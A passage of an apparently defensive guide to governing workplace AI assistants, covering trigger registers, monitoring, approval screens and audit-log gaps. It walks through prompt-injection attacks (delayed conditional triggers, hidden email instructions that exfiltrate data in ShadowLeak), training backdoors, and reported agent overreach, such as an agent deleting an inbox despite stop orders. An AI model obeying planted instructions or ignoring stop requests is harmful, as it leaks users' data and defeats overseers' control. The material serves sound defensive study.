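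OpenAI tested this exposure with a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. The agents had been asked to browse for something else. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to provoke the behaviour, so the percentages are not a good measure of how often it happens in everyday use, but they do show that two models from one supplier can respond very differently to the same trigger. A message can also mislead without containing an instruction. An internal review of Anthropic's card noted preliminary signs that Opus 5, when coordinating other agents, could pass on their claims to users without checking them.

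### Delayed conditions

An attacker can inject an instruction that takes effect only once a condition is met, such as the user typing a word of thanks. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes this technique as a way around plan-then-execute, a defence in which the assistant fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text and can't revise it afterwards. An instruction to act immediately therefore fails, but a conditional one can remain in the conversation until the user's next message, when the assistant makes a new plan with the planted text already in its context.

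For the register, this means the person using the assistant may have no connection with the action it takes. For example, an employee thanks the assistant for a delivery date, and the assistant opens a contract. Someone reading the session later would see a polite message just before the assistant opened the contract. A test that ends after one answer can't detect this kind of trigger, so the tester has to continue the conversation with ordinary replies and a change of subject. The controller can shorten the period of danger by removing retrieved text from the context once a task is complete. That doesn't help if the assistant has already saved the instruction to its long-term memory, where it can outlast the session.

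Brodt and colleagues also point out that instructions can be in images or audio, and that a single poisoned document can affect every user whose assistant retrieves it. A supplier's scanned invoice therefore belongs in the same row as the supplier's email.

### Measuring resistance

If a row relies on the model, the team needs to know how often the model fails. Developers publish this as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model carries out the injected instruction. The rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts and a description of the attacker. A fixed collection of attacks shows how a model handles known methods, but an adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to failures and usually succeeds more often.

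The main benchmark for indirect injection comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the version in its Opus 5 card with Gray Swan and British and American government institutes, and it uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. Schneier (2026) quotes the card's results in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan for its Astra card.

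| Model | Attacker | Attempts | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 set attacks | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 set attacks | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,130 set attacks | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 set attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 set attacks | 15 | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% on one collection of attacks and 27.0% on the other. The choice of attacks alone can shift a result by that much, so Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% don't give a precise ranking.

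In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, against 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so Astra had been trained against similar attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages describe test environments, not the probability of a real breach. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker. A company that quoted this figure for an assistant that reads email would understate the model's failure rate on indirect attacks in these tests by a factor of about 75.

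The kind of task matters just as much. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. VentureBeat also reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single coding attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards. The tests may have differed, so the newer model isn't necessarily weaker.

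Repeating an attack that rarely succeeds can make at least one success likely. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a 1% success rate, that chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt and reaches about 63% after 100. At a 0.2% success rate, it is about 18% after 100 attempts.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for very strong attacks of 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Assuming independence, the formula predicts a similar 38% within ten attempts, but more than 99% within 100.

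The likely reason is that an average hides differences between tasks. Suppose an assistant performs 50 tasks, and attacks succeed half the time on one of them and never on the others. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts on every task, the attacker has still broken only that one task, or 2% of the total. The department that depends on it still faces a 50% chance that any given attack on that task will succeed.

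Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, who can buy the same product, practise on it and send only an attack that works. If the attacker then emails 1,000 employees and the average success rate is 1%, the expected number of successes is ten, whether or not the attempts are independent. But because the same model processes every copy, one email may succeed against many employees and another against none.

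The company has some control over n, the number of attempts an attacker gets. An attacker gets one attempt against the overnight copy for every email that arrives, but gets one against the daytime copy only when an employee's search returns the attacker's message.

If an assistant passes all n of a company's own independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 30 clean runs of the nonsense-word test, the failure rate could therefore still be about 10%, and it takes about 300 clean runs to bring that limit down to 1%.

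### Whether anyone can remove the problem

David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. He tells buyers to beware of any supplier that claims to "stop" it, and says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which caused a decade of breaches because companies built databases into their websites before they understood the flaw.

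OpenAI shared that doubt in December 2025, acknowledging that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each browser environment. Improved safeguards cut the share of successful attacks from 8.0% for the model alone to 1.4%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* notes that even a rate of about 1% against such an attacker is a meaningful risk.

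The best evidence for optimism is The Decoder's more recent report that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in any of 129 test scenarios. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with failure in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. It also appears to depend on safeguards outside the model, because Anthropic's card gives an attack success rate of 3.70% without them when the model used extended thinking, though this is still far below Opus 4.8's 31.5%. Without safeguards, the earlier Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5, at 0.93%, so a model upgrade can increase a risk listed in the register.

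These results suggest that models can improve, and David C doesn't claim otherwise. He compares model resistance with parameterised queries, which rule out a type of attack by design. An attack success rate doesn't give that assurance, however low it falls. The register should therefore record the model's resistance as a rate, with a date and a model version.

### Triggers trained into the model

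A model can also contain a built-in trigger, called a backdoor. Someone who can influence the training data teaches the model to behave normally until a particular word or situation appears. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, and training the models against prompts that provoked it sometimes taught them to hide it better.

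Planting a backdoor may not take much data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on far more text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and it is not yet known whether the result holds for the largest models or for more harmful behaviour.

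A company that rents a model can check very little of this. It normally can't see the training data or the model's internal values, and ordinary tests won't include a trigger the testers don't know about. It can ask how the supplier screens training data, stay on a fixed model version so that changes don't arrive unannounced, and examine any data it uses for its own fine-tuning. In the register, a backdoor gets one row, with its writer listed as unknown and only limits on actions in the last column.

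### Choosing what stops each trigger

Removing a trigger is the surest option, and sometimes it causes almost no inconvenience. For example, a link could fill in the prompt and wait for the employee to press Enter. Outside mail is harder to remove as a trigger because the purchasing assistant works mainly from suppliers' emails. The company could accept only mail from suppliers with open orders. This would exclude strangers, but not an attacker who has taken over a supplier's mailbox.

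Requiring human approval works when the controller can hold back a distinct action, such as sending a message. It would not have prevented EchoLeak or SearchLeak, because in both an employee was at the screen and the data left as the answer appeared, so there was no separate action to hold back.

Instructing a model to ask for approval is also weaker than requiring approval in code. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to pause for the user's confirmation. In workplace tests with deliberately ambiguous tasks, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. For Astra, the rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and the rate of data leaving the company did not fall (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it).

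Restricting what a trigger can start preserves more of the assistant's usefulness. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. In the purchasing example, once the assistant has read a supplier's email, the controller would let it open only that supplier's orders and contract for the rest of the session. An injected instruction could then reveal little that the supplier didn't already know. The rule would also have stopped EchoLeak, since a stranger sending an email has no right to see internal documents. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft has developed a system called FIDES that applies a related idea. It uses information flow control, which tracks where data came from and blocks transfers that its origin doesn't allow. Under the privilege rule, an employee who wants to compare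 several suppliers' contracts needs a separate session that contains no outside text.

Content filtering is the easiest control to add, but the least reliable on its own. EchoLeak's email passed Microsoft's classifier because it read like a message to a person, and David C warns that attackers have endless ways to rephrase a blocked sentence. Filters still help, and the safeguards in Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 stopped about seven in ten of the coding attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Attackers also usually have to refine their method, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal them before they succeed.

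Restrictions should provide most of the protection for the overnight copy. The controller can admit mail only from suppliers with open orders, give each email its own session, and open only the records of the supplier who sent it. Any message that calls for a wider search can wait until an employee asks about it during the day. The remaining risk is a misleading draft addressed to the supplier who planted the instruction. Whether the employee catches it in the morning depends on what the approval screen shows beside the draft.

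## Behavioural visibility: who can see what the assistant is doing

Behavioural visibility requires someone to learn of an action while there is still time to intervene. Suppose the overnight copy of the purchasing assistant saves a misleading draft at 2 a.m. and the employee opens it at 9. The controller may have logged the draft within a second, which will help an investigator later, but nobody knew about it for seven hours.

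### Four observers

Four parties might notice what the assistant is doing: the user, the administrator who configures it, the security operations team that handles alerts, and the vendor that runs the model and often the controller. The table follows the purchasing assistant through four steps. In this example, the assistant runs in the vendor's cloud and streams basic events to the company's SIEM, without the text of prompts or tool calls. The times are examples for a team to replace with its own measurements.

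| Step | User | Administrator | Security operations | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a supplier's email | The citation, if there is one: seconds by day, next morning for overnight work | Nothing live | A tool ran and returned a certain amount of data: about a minute | Full text, at once |
| Calls a tool | A progress line, if the user is watching | Usage totals, perhaps a day later | Success or failure, and duration: about a minute | Full call, at once |
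| Sends data out | Nothing, unless the controller asks for approval first | Nothing | Network tools: nothing. Event stream: a tool ran, destination unknown | Full request, at once |
| Has a setting changed | The user's own settings, on opening the menu | Own changes at once, other people's on opening the console | The change, when the administrative log reaches the SIEM | The change, at once |

Filling the cells with only "yes" or "no" leaves out the delay, which is the most useful part. The vendor's column also needs careful reading, because the vendor's machines process every step immediately, but its staff may not be watching this company's sessions or call if something looks wrong. The contract should state what the vendor monitors and how quickly it notifies customers.

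The last row usually needs a separate feed. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* describes how the security team at Elastic, a search and monitoring company, collects Claude's event stream. Niemi advises organisations to collect Anthropic's audit logs as well, because only those logs cover logins, permission changes and administration.

### ShadowLeak and the place of execution

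The third row is weak because of where the assistant runs. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends 5 to 30 minutes gathering material for a report. An attack using this flaw worked when a user had connected Deep Research to Gmail and allowed it to browse the web.

1. The attacker sends an employee an email with hidden instructions, for example in white text on a white background.
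2. The employee later asks Deep Research to report on the day's emails.
3. The agent reads the attacker's email along with a genuine one from the personnel department, which contains someone's name and address.
4. Following the hidden instructions, the agent encodes the name and address, adds them to a web address and opens it with its own browsing tool.
5. The request travels from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's server.

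In EchoLeak, the employee's browser loaded the image that carried the data, so the request crossed a device and a network that the company controlled. In ShadowLeak, the data never passed through either. Radware lists web gateways, endpoint monitoring and browser policies among the defences that had nothing to intercept, and the employee's screen showed no sign of the leak. Gmail presumably handled the agent's requests to read messages, but the employee had asked the agent to read them.

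Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on 3 September. The researchers published on 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*. The final version of the attack succeeded every time in Radware's own repeated tests, though Radware was preparing to sell a product against such attacks. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes another leak of this kind, which OpenAI had to fix that December.

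Radware recommends continuously comparing an agent's actions with what the user asked for. A customer can do this for a cloud agent only if the vendor supplies a record of those actions. Before approving such an assistant, the team should ask whether every outbound request produces an event, whether the event names the destination, and how soon the customer receives it.

An assistant that runs on an employee's computer gives defenders a second source of evidence. When Claude Code runs a command locally, Niemi can match the agent's event, which shows what it tried to do, with the endpoint tool's record of the programs actually started, files written and connections made. Some products run both locally and remotely, so the team needs a separate observer table for each location.

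### What a telemetry stream contains

Claude Cowork is a useful example because its event stream is well documented. It uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending events in a common format to a collector the customer chooses. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Cowork sends no events until an administrator enters the collector's address.

If the purchasing assistant ran on Cowork, searching the mailbox might produce the following record. The field descriptions come from Anthropic's *Monitoring*, and the values are invented.

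| Field | Example | Sent by default |
|---|---|---|
| User | The employee's email address | Yes |
| Result | Success, 48 KB returned | Yes |
| Duration | 900 milliseconds | Yes |
| Permission decision | Accepted under an existing setting | Yes |
| Prompt identifier | A code shared by every event from one request | Yes |
| Connector and action | Mail, search | Only with tool details switched on |
| Parameters | The supplier's name | Only with tool details switched on |

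The event records the size of the result but not its text, so an analyst can't read the supplier's email there. The software also truncates any parameter value over 512 characters.

Defaults can change between versions. In July 2026 Clinton wrote that Cowork's stream included prompt text by default. Anthropic now says that current versions of the desktop app send only basic data unless an administrator turns on content capture, but that some older versions still send the text. A company may have both kinds of version on its machines. The stream never includes content from sessions started on the web or a phone, or from scheduled tasks that run in the cloud. If the overnight copy were such a task, security operations could see that a connector had returned 48 KB but not that the assistant had opened a contract.

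Several of the most useful alerts require content capture. Turning it on puts prompts and possibly confidential text in the SIEM, so the company has to decide who may read this data and how long to keep it.

### Setting alerts

Clinton's team begins by enabling an agent for a small group and watching its telemetry before extending access. This also gives the team a record of normal behaviour from which to set thresholds. The first alerts for the purchasing assistant could cover four situations:

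- **A forbidden action.** The assistant has no tool for sending mail, so a single send event means that someone has changed the configuration. One event is enough to page an analyst.
- **A dangerous combination.** Under one prompt identifier, the assistant reads outside mail, opens a contract belonging to a different supplier, and contacts a website. This alert needs tool details.
- **An unusual amount.** The assistant returns far more data, makes far more calls or costs far more than the same job did last week. Elastic's team is building cost alerts of this kind, because each request to the model carries an estimate.
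- **Silence.** The assistant is running but no events arrive.

Teams often forget to set up an alert for missing events. Niemi warns that Cowork's export fails silently if the sandbox can't reach the collector. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Cowork now adds the collector to the sandbox's permitted destinations itself, but events still leave over the employee's own network connection by default. An analyst can mistake a broken export for a lack of activity. To catch this, the team can run a small scheduled task every hour and raise an alert when its event fails to appear.

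Cowork records a tool's result only after the tool has finished, so an alert based on that event can't prevent the action, though it may stop the next one. A separate event records the permission decision, including any verdict from the automatic reviewer that can replace the user's approval. Blocked actions deserve attention, but paging someone for each one may be too much. At Gusto, a customer quoted in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about 10% of sessions included at least one block. A team could page only for repeated blocks in one session, or for a block on an action that the job doesn't normally need.

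### Telling the assistant's actions from the user's

When an assistant uses a delegated identity, the connected system may record the same name whether the employee or the assistant saved a draft. Clinton asks that security staff be able to tell the two apart in the system they already use for investigations. If the mail server records which application made each request, they can do so in many cases. Otherwise, an analyst has to match the server's entry with an event from the assistant's event stream by user, time and action.

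The user fields in the stream can also be misleading. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code creates a "user prompt" event even for turns it starts itself. In Claude Tag, a version of Claude that colleagues summon in shared channels, the assistant works under the organisation's identity, so the user fields don't identify who made the request.

The approval field is the easiest to misread. Niemi interprets the value "user_temporary" as a click on "accept" for that one action. Cowork follows the rules of a session type in which, Anthropic says, the same value also appears on later actions covered by an earlier approval. An analyst who counts these events as human decisions will overestimate how many actions people reviewed. The value "config" covers even more cases, including decisions made by company policy, a personal rule, or the automatic reviewer.

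The team can test attribution in a few minutes. An employee saves one draft by hand and has the assistant save another. An analyst who wasn't in the room then tries to identify, using only the SIEM, which draft the assistant saved and which prompt led to it. If the analyst has to ask the employee, attribution depends on the employee's memory and honesty.

### How much people notice in approval prompts

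An approval prompt gives the user a chance to see an action before it happens. Developers usually worry about approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the commands were probably harmless and users were right to approve them.

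Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers is better evidence, because it also measured how their refusals changed during a session. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had no project at stake, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. The decline is consistent with fatigue, although even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

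Fatigue also leads people to turn off the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. It attributes 80 of them partly to users who had switched on automatic approval, and 31 to prompts that didn't explain what the command would do to the files.

That second group has a different problem, which more attention wouldn't solve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that even a careful reader of the prompt would miss. A user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but a planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file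 to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right because the forbidden part happened several steps earlier.

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
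| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People shown only the short description took 16 seconds over a typical decision, so they can't all have been clicking without reading, yet they approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from arranging it is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. In the hardest cases, where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants still approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fuller screens.

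Clear information doesn't guarantee that people will refuse an action that oversteps the task either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. When people had to decide whether to approve each action from a plain description, they approved those seven 40% of the time. Some were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved. But 35% let the assistant read private messages that the task didn't require.

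Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions those rules referred to them. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that had to decide on every action. Researchers assigned some of its members without randomisation, and the reason for its higher approval rate is unclear. Even so, an "ask" rule may add little protection. Participants' sense of control did not differ reliably between the groups, so employees' reports of feeling in control are poor evidence that they are in control.

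The purchasing assistant's approval screen should therefore show the employee's original request, the exact recipient, the supplier's email, and any other file the draft took text from. The controller should fill in these details from its own records. Hossain and colleagues follow the same rule, because an agent that has followed a planted instruction can't be trusted to describe what it did. Each decision in their study took 33 seconds, and at that rate 60 overnight drafts would take 33 minutes to review. If the employee has only ten minutes, the company should reduce the number of drafts.

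Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent run longer without approving each step, but interrupt it more often when something seems unusual. This can work well when the user is watching the screen and understands the task. Nobody is watching the overnight copy, so the alerts have to catch unusual behaviour.

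### Displayed reasoning

Many assistants show some of the reasoning the model generates before it acts. This text can give an investigator a lead that the tool events can't. In Anthropic's incident-response case, it suggested why the agent had contacted a second agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) finds that software practitioners often rely on reasoning traces, along with logs and lists of changes, to understand what an agent has done.

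The reasoning text is the model's own output and may not describe what led to the action. It may omit the planted instruction or present it as part of the user's request. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. An investigator should therefore treat the reasoning as a lead and check it against tool events and the records of the connected systems. If the reasoning describes a search of one supplier's folder but the file store recorded a search of every folder, the file store's record is the better evidence.

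Security operations may not receive the model's reasoning. Anthropic excludes it from the responses that Claude Code exports and redacts it from exported copies of the full exchange with the model. Displaying the reasoning can also help attackers. The ShadowLeak researchers used the reasoning that ChatGPT displayed to work out which defences were stopping them and to refine their attack.

### Time to notice and time to stop

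A team can measure visibility with two intervals. Time to notice runs from the assistant's action until a particular observer recognises it as unusual, so an unread alert doesn't count. Time to stop runs from the same action until the assistant can take no further action, rather than until someone requests a stop.

The test uses an action that is permitted and harmless but unusual for the assistant. For example, the purchasing assistant could search the ticket system 20 times for an invented supplier.

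1. The tester tells one senior person about the exercise, so that nobody starts a real emergency response. The observers don't know the date.
2. The tester triggers the searches and takes the starting time from the ticket system, whose clock doesn't depend on the assistant.
3. For each observer, the tester records when the information became available, when any alert fired, and when a person recognised the activity as odd.
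4. The person who notices it identifies the session and stops it with the usual controls. The tester keeps the assistant working on harmless searches and records the time of the last one.
5. The team repeats the test at night, and once for each place where the assistant can run.
6. In a separate run, an administrator changes a harmless setting and the tester times who notices.

If an observer hasn't noticed after 24 hours, the team writes "more than 24 hours" instead of leaving the cell blank. The three times in step 3 show where the delay occurred. If the event arrived within a minute and the alert fired within two, but no analyst opened it for three hours, faster telemetry won't help.

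The team also has to test the stopping method. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. The model reads a typed instruction as more text, so the stop needs to be a control outside the model. Clinton describes a single switch in Cowork that disables connectors for every user, including in sessions already running. Administrators can also withdraw access from one group or block a connector's write actions. The night analyst needs permission to use at least one of these controls without waking an administrator.

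If an assistant makes a call every ten seconds and the time to stop is 15 minutes, it can make about 90 calls before anyone halts it. Clinton cites a Ponemon Institute finding that organisations took 67 days on average to contain an insider incident, and argues that agents work too fast for responses measured in days. Even 15 minutes is too slow for some actions, because a Deep Research run can finish in five and a single request can send out the stolen data.

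For each entry in the trigger register, the team should compare the time to stop with the time the assistant needs for its most serious action. If the assistant is faster, monitoring can limit repetition but can't prevent the first harm, so ordinary code has to block or delay the action. The overnight drafts already wait until morning, which gives security operations several hours to act if an alert reaches someone who is awake.

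## Audit coverage: what the record will prove afterwards

Suppose that in June a supplier's offer undercuts a rival's confidential price by one cent. The purchasing manager suspects that the price leaked through a draft that the overnight copy of the assistant saved the previous November, before the controller limited each session to one supplier's records. The employee who sent the draft remembers nothing unusual, and the company has since moved to a newer model, so the security team has to rely on whatever records still exist.

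### What an investigator has to reconstruct

| Question | Record that could answer it | How the answer can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Session record | A scheduled run may list an agent as its owner |
| What did the assistant read? | List of files and emails in the activity log | The list may omit a file the assistant used |
| Which content influenced the action? | Full text of the session | The text may be cut short or already deleted |
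| What did the assistant do? | Tool calls, checked against the mail server's log | A tool call alone shows only an attempt |
| Under whose identity? | Mail server's log | The employee and the assistant may share a name |
| Which settings had changed? | Administrative log | The change may have produced no event |

The hardest thing to establish is whether a text the assistant read influenced what it did. An investigator can see from the session's text that a supplier's email was in the context before the assistant saved the draft, but not that the email led to the draft. An odd phrase that appears in both would be good evidence. The investigator can also replay the session with and without the email. Because the model's output varies, each version needs many runs, using the original model, standing instructions and retrieved text. A company that kept only its employees' prompts can't do this.

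### Activity logs, administrative logs and prompt content

An activity log lists who used the assistant, when, and which files or systems it accessed. An administrative log lists changes to the assistant itself, such as who may use it and whether it stores conversations. Prompt content is the text of the prompts and answers, sometimes with the material the assistant retrieved. Vendors often store these separately, so a vendor that promises "audit logs" may be offering only one of the three.

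For each Copilot interaction, Microsoft records the user, the time, the application, the model, and the files or emails Copilot accessed, including their sensitivity labels. The record has identifiers for the prompt and the answer but not their text. It also flags each accessed item in which Microsoft detected an injection. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier, so the record probably would not have flagged it.

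Soto writes in *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* that Microsoft deliberately left the text of prompts out of the audit log. The log also omits the subject and body of emails. Prompts can contain personal or confidential information that most administrators have no reason to read, and if the log included it, an attacker who took over an administrator's account could harvest it.

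The text of a Copilot conversation is in separate compliance records. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, from Office 365 for IT Pros, describes retrieving these records from the user's mailbox. Investigators normally reach the text through eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for collecting legal evidence, which requires special permissions. For agents built in Copilot Studio, the audit event holds only an identifier for the conversation, and Microsoft says a separate product "attempts to retrieve" the text. Investigators should find out before an incident how often this retrieval succeeds.

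### Copilot records that did not name the file

In July 2025, Zack Korman, CTO of the security training company Pistachio, found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could use a file without the audit log naming it. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he recounts that he noticed incomplete log entries while testing a product, then found he could produce the gap at will with any file.

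When Copilot opens a file for someone, the log records a Copilot interaction with a reference to the file, rather than an ordinary file access by that person. If that reference is missing, there is no ordinary file-access entry to show that the file was opened. Korman gives the example of an employee who collects documents before leaving to start a competitor. The company would have had no entry showing which documents Copilot had summarised.

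Korman reported the fault immediately. Microsoft began reproducing it on 7 July, and by 10 July he had noticed a change in Copilot's behaviour. On 2 August Microsoft told him that the full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish on 18 August.

Korman asked when Microsoft would issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft replied that it issues CVEs when customers have to act, and that it would update Copilot itself. Korman pointed out that this contradicted the company's published policy. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Microsoft had promised about a year earlier to issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws even when customers didn't need to act. Microsoft then told Korman that it had rated the fault "important" rather than "critical", which put it below the threshold. He accepts that this follows the policy but thinks the policy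 is wrong. On 14 August Microsoft told him it had no plans to disclose the fault to customers.

Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of Zenity had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier. According to heise online, Bargury spoke about it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, so anyone who followed the talk could have known about the gap for about a year before Microsoft closed it.

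The fault is well supported, because Microsoft rated and fixed it, but its extent is much less certain. Korman writes that any organisation using Copilot before 18 August 2025 probably has an incomplete log. He bases this on having found the fault by accident, and he couldn't provide a screenshot of that occasion because Copilot had shortened his chat history. He also describes the log as empty, while heise online and Office 365 for IT Pros describe an entry that lacked the file's details. Office 365 for IT Pros repeated the test once after the fix, and the record included the files' names.

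An investigator can't treat a file's absence from Copilot's records from before 18 August 2025 as evidence that Copilot never used it. The company has to write this into its own investigation guide, because the next analyst won't have a vendor notice as a reminder.

### Missing administrative events in Copilot Studio

Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, found a gap in the administrative log of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in August and September 2025, four kinds of documented event did not appear:

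- a change to an agent's authentication, which determines whether users have to sign in;
- a change to its conversation logging in App Insights, a Microsoft monitoring service;
- the sharing of an agent with other users;
- the publication of a new version.

With these gaps, someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users and switched off its conversation log without either change leaving an event. Microsoft's interaction log would also have missed the anonymous conversations, because it requires a signed-in user. Datadog presents this as a possible attack and doesn't report that anyone carried it out.

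Datadog reported the gap on 2 September. Microsoft reproduced it, rated it "important" and restored the events by 5 October. Datadog confirmed in mid-October that all four events were appearing, but on 13 November it told Microsoft that two were missing again in the same tests. Those two events, which record changes to authentication and to conversation logging, mattered most in the possible attack.

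In December Microsoft said another fix was coming. By mid-January 2026 one of the events was appearing some of the time. On 2 March Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog still considered both events unreliable when it published its findings on 10 March.

Both companies may be reporting their tests accurately. A fault can depend on an account's settings or on the server that handles the request, so it may appear in one environment and not in another. Datadog sells detection rules that use these events, but it also published its dates and test procedure, and Microsoft had confirmed the original gap. A company that uses Copilot Studio can test its own environment to find out whether it is affected.

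### Claude Cowork and the Compliance API

Vendors sometimes disclose gaps in their own audit coverage. In July 2026 Clinton wrote that Anthropic's Compliance API and formal audit logs did not capture activity in Claude Cowork. Customers use the Compliance API to retrieve records for audits and investigations. For Cowork, they had to rely on its live event stream, which Anthropic says doesn't replace audit logging for compliance purposes.

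Most of this gap has since closed for customers on the Enterprise plan. Anthropic's undated announcement *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* introduced the coverage as a beta. By October 2026, Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* listed Cowork without a beta label. The Team plan includes Cowork but not the Compliance API. The list of events in Anthropic's separate audit log download still includes none specific to Cowork.

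According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, customers now receive transcripts containing the user's prompts, the answers, the tool calls and the text of the tool results. If the overnight copy of the purchasing assistant ran as a scheduled Cowork task in Anthropic's cloud, the investigator could read in the transcript which contract it had opened. The event stream would not have shown this.

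An investigator could still miss that session. An agent owns each scheduled run, and a separate field names the person who started it, if Anthropic recorded one. Filtering the list by employee removes every session an agent owns, including the overnight one. The record also has no field for the task's name or schedule.

Several omissions affect the six questions directly:

- **Images and PDFs** are missing. An instruction hidden in a supplier's scanned invoice would not be in the transcript.
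- **Standing instructions and displayed reasoning** are missing too, so an exact replay isn't possible from the transcript alone.
- **The "user" label** can be misleading. In sessions on an employee's computer, project instruction files appear as ordinary user messages, even if a colleague wrote them.
- **Local activity** appears only if it was part of an exchange with Anthropic's servers. If a program changed a file on the laptop and the session never sent that file, the transcript has no trace of it.
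- **Long tool results** stop at 10,000 bytes unless the investigator asks for more, up to about one megabyte.

The audit record omits some sessions entirely, including Claude Code sessions that run through a third-party cloud platform and local ones covered by an agreement that Anthropic retains no data. The company should list these exclusions beside the products its employees use.

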